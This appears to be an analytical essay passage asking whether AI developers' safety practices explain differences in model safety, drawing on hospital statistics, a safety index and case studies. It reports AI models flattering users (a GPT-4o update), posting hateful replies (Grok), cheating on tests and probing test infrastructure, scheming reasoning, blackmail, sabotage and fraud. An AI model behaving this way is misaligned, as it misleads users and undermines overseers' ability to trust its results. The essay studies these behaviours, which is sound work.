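Safety outcomes are often rarer than profits or woven cloth, so chance has more influence on rankings. Spiegelhalter, Thomas and colleagues (1996) give a well-known case in *BUGS Examples*, a set of worked problems for a statistics program. Twelve hospitals carried out 2,814 heart operations on babies, and 208 of the babies died, or 7.4 per cent. The example uses a hierarchical model with partial pooling to estimate each hospital's true risk. These are five of the twelve:

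| Hospital | Deaths | Operations | Raw death rate (%) | Estimate after partial pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 47 | 0.0 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 211 | 3.8 | 5 |
| D | 46 | 810 | 5.7 | 6 |
| B | 18 | 148 | 12.2 | 10 |
| H | 31 | 215 | 14.4 | 12 |

The raw death rates of the best and worst hospitals differ by 14 percentage points, and pooling cuts the gap to about seven. Hospital A ranks first on the raw rates because it had no deaths in 47 operations, but a hospital with average risk would match that record about once in 37 times. After pooling, hospitals A and E have the same estimated death rate.

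The twelve raw rates have a variance of 14.8 squared percentage points. If all the hospitals had shared the same true risk, chance would have produced a variance of about 4.6. So nearly a third of the variance was probably noise, and the rest reflected real differences in risk. Some of those differences may have come from the patients, because the example doesn't adjust for how ill the babies were. Comparing AI models that received different prompts poses the same problem.

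Partial pooling can also hide a real danger. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (2010), Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues studied 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 American hospitals. The model behind Medicare's public ratings pulled the estimated death rates of hospitals with few such patients strongly towards the national average. But these hospitals tend to have higher death rates, so the model made them look safer than they were. Adding each hospital's number of patients to the model improved its predictions.

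A hierarchical model of AI safety could make the same error with small developers. If developers with one or two AI models also tend to do less safety testing, pulling their estimates towards the overall average would make them look safer than they are. Researchers could reduce the problem by including developer size in the hierarchical model, so that it compares small developers with other small developers.

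### Few developers, fast releases and copying

The statistical lessons about samples, methods and causes apply to AI almost unchanged, but the economists' conclusions about the size and persistence of company effects apply much less well.

One obstacle to measuring the developer's share in AI is the small number of companies. Wang and colleagues' main comparison had seven developers, while Misangyi and colleagues had 1,512 corporate parents. If the true developer share were 28 per cent, Vanneste's average for corporate parents, a study of seven developers with five models each would find no developer effect at all about one time in ten, and would estimate a share of 50 per cent or more about as often. Researchers have argued over the parent's share for decades, with hundreds of companies in each dataset, so the first few AI studies probably won't settle the developer's share.

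AI products also change much faster than factories. A weaving plant keeps its looms and many of its workers from one year to the next, so we would expect some persistence in its productivity. An AI developer may replace its models several times in the same period, with new data and new training methods. In Ford and colleagues' comparison of four developers, a line fitted to attack success rates from one generation to the next has a slope of 0.50, which suggests that a developer 10 points below the average in one generation would be 5 points below it in the next. That is slightly less persistence than American plants show in productivity over a year, though four companies are far too few to tell whether the difference is real.

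The biggest difference between AI and other industries may be how easily companies can copy each other. The Indian owners often didn't know what better-run firms were doing, and nine years later little had spread between firms. AI developers can read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train on the outputs of each other's models. If a safety method spreads within months, its inventor will lead only briefly, and the developer's share of the variance will shrink as the others catch up, even though everyone's models become safer. Safety methods that depend on private data or on a company's willingness to delay a launch are harder to copy, so the differences they create could last much longer.

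## Whether company practice is the main means of making models safer

A few months of advice raised productivity at the Indian weaving plants, and weaker AI developers might likewise improve by adopting stronger ones' methods. But the claim that company practice is the main means of making models safer goes further. It needs four premises:

1. Developers' models differ in safety, and the differences persist from one release to the next.
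2. The cause is what developers choose to do about safety, not their data, product mix or resources.
3. Other developers can copy those practices.
4. Copying them would improve safety more than other measures would.

The conclusion could be true even if premise 1 were false. If developers changed their methods with every release, each might produce some safe models and some unsafe ones. There would then be no lasting safety gap between companies, even though their practices determined how safe each model was. The conclusion could also be false even if the first three premises were true, because a new law or a research discovery might improve safety more than copying does.

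### Variance share and leverage

A variance share measures how well the developer's name predicts a model's safety score. Leverage is how much safety would change if a practice changed. The two can differ greatly. For example, machine guards that every factory had could prevent many injuries without explaining any of the difference in injury rates between factories.

Suppose that models without safety training comply with 80 per cent of harmful requests, and that every developer's safety training cuts this to about 10 per cent:

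| Developer | Harmful requests its models comply with (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 9, 13 | 9 |
| B | 6, 10, 14 | 10 |
| C | 7, 11, 15 | 11 |

The squared distances from the overall average add up to 102, and differences between developers account for 6 of that. The developer therefore explains 6 per cent of the variance, less than the 25 per cent that randomly assigned developer labels would explain on average. Yet safety training raises measured safety by 70 percentage points at a typical developer.

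If we add a developer D that skips the training, with models at 76, 80 and 84 per cent, the share explained by developer rises to 99 per cent, although the training works exactly as well as before.

Premise 4 depends instead on how much the other developers would gain by copying the best one. If B and C matched A's results, the average in the table would fall from 10 to 9 per cent. With D included, the average would fall from 27.5 to 9 per cent, almost entirely because D would improve. The 70-point difference is a good reason for A, B and C to keep their safety training, but it doesn't show that they have much to learn from each other.

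The developer can also explain a large share of the variation in safety when copying the safer developer would achieve little. If all of company A's models complied with 1.0 per cent of harmful requests and all of company B's with 1.1 per cent, the developer would explain all the variation. Yet by copying A, B would prevent only one harmful answer per thousand harmful requests.

### How well the differences persist

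The evidence for premise 1 is mixed. The four developers that Ford and colleagues studied stayed in the same order from one generation of models to the next, but their earlier attack success rates predicted the later ones well only after the earlier rates were adjusted towards the average.

Reward hacking gives more reason for caution. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's December test, but the two companies' models had cheated often on other tests earlier in 2026. MIRI cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as the result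 of looking up a known answer.

These tests show that a company's low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Without rivals' scores on the same tasks, they can't show that Anthropic was behind its rivals, and they may have given models more reason to misbehave than Gray Swan's did.

The order of the companies has changed on some measures, as have their scores. Google moved from behind Anthropic to slightly ahead on prompt injection. Such changes count against premise 1 even though it requires only the order to last, not the scores.

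### What happens when one company changes its practice

Comparing a company with itself over time tests premise 2 better than comparing it with its rivals. A company's owners, resources and products usually change little from one week to the next, so they can't easily explain a sudden change in behaviour.

#### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. In one stage of training, several such signals are used to score a model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers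 more likely.

Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably increased the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

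The case is persuasive because the reversal was quick. OpenAI's model was more sycophantic after the update and more balanced after the company withdrew it, so neither OpenAI's wealth nor its range of products can explain the difference. But OpenAI did not isolate the practice responsible. It introduced the new reward signal together with other changes, including fresher data, which isn't a safety practice. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and the size of the effect is unknown because the company published no sycophancy rates for the two versions.

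The failure in testing is easier to identify. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and began adding one afterwards. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials look good. Other developers could adopt both changes without OpenAI's data or computing power.

#### xAI's instructions to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people on the social network X through the account @grok. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI updated code upstream of that account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The next day Grok posted replies with Nazi references, some unprompted, and xAI paused the account's replies that evening.

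The company then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see the effect. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it blamed three instructions, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. The instruction about tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread.

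This case comes closest of the three to isolating a practice, because the faulty update was to code and instructions around the model, and xAI experimented with those instructions. But the statement doesn't give the rates of harmful replies or the number of trials, so outsiders can't check how much each line of the instructions mattered.

Another possible cause is a change xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new instructions told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Both changes were xAI's decisions, so this uncertainty is about which practice was to blame. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed, which is a bigger problem for premise 2 because a differently trained model might have received the same instructions and still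 refused to post hate speech.

A safety test could easily have missed the problem. The instructions governed Grok's replies on X, so researchers who accessed Grok another way might have tested it without those instructions.

In both of these cases, a company made its model worse. That is good evidence that practice matters, but not that better practice can improve a model by as much, since a single bad instruction can undo months of safety work.

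#### Google's falling cheating rates

Google's results show the opposite. In Gray Swan's test, the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is the best-measured case, because an outside company gave both generations the same test.

Google's approach to safety also seems to have changed. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a framework with four main areas of risk and only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a full alignment assessment, including a section on cheating and overreach, and a company that measures cheating is better able to train against it.

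But Google didn't isolate the effect of that change. A new generation of models can differ in data, size, capability and training methods, and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Google's cheaper line. Any of these differences could have lowered the cheating rate. The reports also describe what Google assessed, which may differ from what it changed in training.

Not every measure of safety has improved with each Gemini release. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini 3.1 showed more reasoning related to scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of a model) than versions 3.0 and 2.5. A reader who commented on the study cited this finding and asked whether 3.1 was less well aligned or just better at recognising opportunities to scheme. Greater capability could also explain part of Google's improvement on cheating.

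Research inside companies has come closer to isolating the effect of a single practice than comparisons of released models have. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious misalignment. This suggests preventing cheating in training could have benefits well beyond accurate test scores.

### Do company safety grades predict behaviour?

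If practice causes the differences between developers, companies with better practices should have safer models. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) are one way to check this. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven independent experts grade nine companies. The experts used 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

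The grades already include behavioural tests. One domain, Current Harms, has nine indicators, and four of them are sets of safety benchmarks, including Stanford's HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's tests. A comparison between a company's overall grade and its models' behaviour would therefore be partly circular. The table separates Current Harms from the other five domains by converting their letter grades to numbers on the Index's own scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0:

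| Company | Overall score | Current Harms | Average of the other five domains | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 2.52 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.12 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.94 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | 1.12 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | 0.34 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | 0.48 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.54 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 0.14 | No |
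| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.14 | No |

The rank correlation between Current Harms and the other five domains is 0.73, but this is weaker support for premise 2 than it looks. With only nine companies, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.94, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. The correlation also depends entirely on the top three companies, since it is only 0.06 among the other six.

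Even 0.73 may overstate how well practice predicts behaviour. Current Harms also covers privacy, watermarking and military work, which aren't model behaviour. A reviewer who graded more than one domain may also have let an impression of a company carry over from one domain to another. Outsiders can't check this because the individual grades are confidential.

Behavioural tests from outside the Index avoid these problems, and they broadly agree with it. Petrova and Burden's scenarios put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral in the same order as the Index does, which would happen by chance one time in 120. The Index therefore agrees with Bosnjakovic's ranking of these five companies as well as the scenarios did. Gray Swan's cheating test covers closed models from only four of the graded companies in any detail. On that test, OpenAI and Anthropic swap places at the top, and Google and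 xAI follow in the same order as in the Index.

The same few companies lead in all three results, so the results don't independently confirm one another. They suggest that company grades alone allow a reasonable guess about which of two companies has the safer models, at least if one of them is Anthropic or OpenAI. But the grades would be much less useful for choosing between particular models or judging a particular hazard. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

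#### What the grades measure besides practice

The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the top five in the ranking. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also give reviewers evidence that they may not find elsewhere. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures. A secretive company would therefore get a low grade even if its engineers were careful, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

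Companies' grades are fairly stable. Seven of the nine companies were also in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and the rank correlation between the two editions is 0.89. Anthropic's score barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.66. Grades could be stable because companies' practices are, but a company's wealth, location and openness about its work are also stable.

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the top four companies are all American and have closed models. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on AI the longest, but he declined to guess which.

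Money can't fully explain the grades, since Google and Meta have far larger revenues than Anthropic but scored lower. Nationality and closed weights can't either, because xAI is an American company with closed models and received an F. But a company may still need a certain amount of money and staff to run a serious safety programme, and beyond that level its choices may matter more.

The practices that the Index grades may not be the company's own. The Index attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to China's regulatory environment. If a law requires every developer in a country to follow a practice, any resulting safety benefit is due at least partly to the law.

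Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of company practice, wealth, country, openness and capability. A regression with a term for each would have to estimate five slopes and an intercept from nine data points.

### Whether the practices can be copied

Premise 3 has fairly good support, at least for protection against misuse. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four flagship systems and found that the weaknesses in two of them were kinds that other developers already defend against.

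One objection is that if the methods are available, the weaker developers should already have adopted them. Ignorance held back many of the Indian plants, but it is a less likely explanation in AI. Developers may hold back because safeguards cost money, delay launches or block harmless requests. In that case, publishing the methods won't be enough, and the incentives will have to change.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to create reputational pressure by making companies' practices comparable. Its two-page summary explains that competition may reward profits over safety. But the full Index also records companies following each other in weakening or dropping safety pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all done this with pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. According to Sabina Nong, who led the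 Index's research, Anthropic once promised to pause alone at certain thresholds and now will only consider it if competitors do the same. That condition makes the practice hard to spread one company at a time.

Some practices also won't transfer to every developer. A company that releases open weights can copy another's training methods and pre-launch tests, but it can't make users run its filters on a model they have downloaded. A training method may also work less well with a different base model or different data. Tests are easier to share than training methods. For example, a sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025, could be useful to almost any developer.

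Copying is also limited by how good the best developer is. For existential safety, meaning readiness to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, the highest grade in the Index was a D+. Even if every company matched the leaders in this domain, they would all still be badly prepared by the reviewers' standards.

### Would copying do more than the alternatives?

No study has used the same units to compare copying the leading developers with other ways of making models safer, and the better option probably depends on the type of harm. Suppose the leading developers' models handle 95 per cent of all use and give unsafe answers 10 per cent of the time, while a weaker developer's models handle the other 5 per cent and give unsafe answers 40 per cent of the time. The weaker developer could copy the leaders, or a research advance could halve every developer's rate of unsafe answers.

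| | Unsafe answers across all use (%) | Unsafe answers at the weakest developer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.5 | 40 |
| Weaker developer copies the leaders | 10.0 | 10 |
| Research halves every rate | 5.8 | 20 |

For accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, average safety across all use matters most, so the research advance does far more good. For deliberate misuse, the weakest developer may matter most because an attacker can choose which model to use, and in that case copying is the better option. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for help with weapons than for sycophancy or errors.

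#### Research advances

When even the best models fail in some way, developers can't fix the problem by copying one another's practices until someone invents a better method. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents in experiments. The same researchers had earlier found related failures, such as blackmail, in models from across the industry, including Anthropic's. However, Wang and colleagues found large differences between companies on blackmail, so copying could still help there.

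The Index's reviewers also doubt some of the methods that leading companies favour, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Both may reveal a problem, but the reviewers object that "detection is not prevention".

Research overlaps with company practice, because much safety research takes place inside AI companies and a discovery protects users only once developers apply it. But a funder who believed that company practice is the main means of making models safer would pay to spread existing methods, while one who doubted it would spend more on finding new ones.

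#### Regulation and shared standards

Laws also work mainly by changing what companies do. As deadlines approached under American and European rules, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The timing suggests the laws had some effect, though the companies might have done so anyway. The frameworks sometimes still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions, so requiring a framework may not make any model safer.

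The institute also points out that Mistral, the leading European developer, came last even though the European Union is a leader in AI regulation. This is weak evidence against regulation because the EU's rules apply to any model sold in Europe, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI. A fair test would compare companies' practices or models before and after a rule took effect, and would preferably include some companies the rule didn't cover.

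Governments can also act without waiting for a company to change its methods. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security. Such an order can limit access to a dangerous model but does not improve the model itself.

Tegmark argues for regulation but accepts much of the argument about practice. He told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, because a company that stopped alone would lose out to its competitors, and he called for binding safety standards for everyone. On this view, company practice has to change, and law is the best way to change it. Whether practice or regulation counts as the "main means" is then mostly a matter of wording. The retreat from voluntary pledges suggests that requiring the same of all companies would work better than persuading them one at a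 time.

Shared standards fall between the two. They can set a minimum that developers with weak safeguards must meet, and buyers can require it before any law does. This helps most against misuse, where the weakest developer matters most. But a standard based on today's best defences will spread current practice without improving it, and a voluntary standard can lose its force as easily as the pledges did.

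#### What the deploying firm can do

A firm that uses a model can also make it safer without the developer's help. In the radiology study, clean evidence cut high-risk errors sharply, although no hospital could supply evidence that good. Changing the instructions is much easier. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions could stop 22 models from cheating on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each model attempted each task under three versions of the instructions, and the researchers audited all 1,518 runs.

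With the ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. They passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent with the strictest instructions, a few lines of text that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

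The instructions didn't work for every model. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Some of the cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. How much a deploying firm can achieve therefore depends partly on the model it chooses, and perhaps on how the developer trained that model to follow instructions. A firm's instructions also can't protect anyone from an attacker who runs a different model without them.

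Kouremetis's design could also provide the comparison that premise 4 lacks, because every model attempted the same tasks under the same three sets of instructions. Researchers could group the models by developer and compare how much cheating falls when a firm switches to the best developer's models with how much it falls when the firm adds the strict instructions to the models it already uses.
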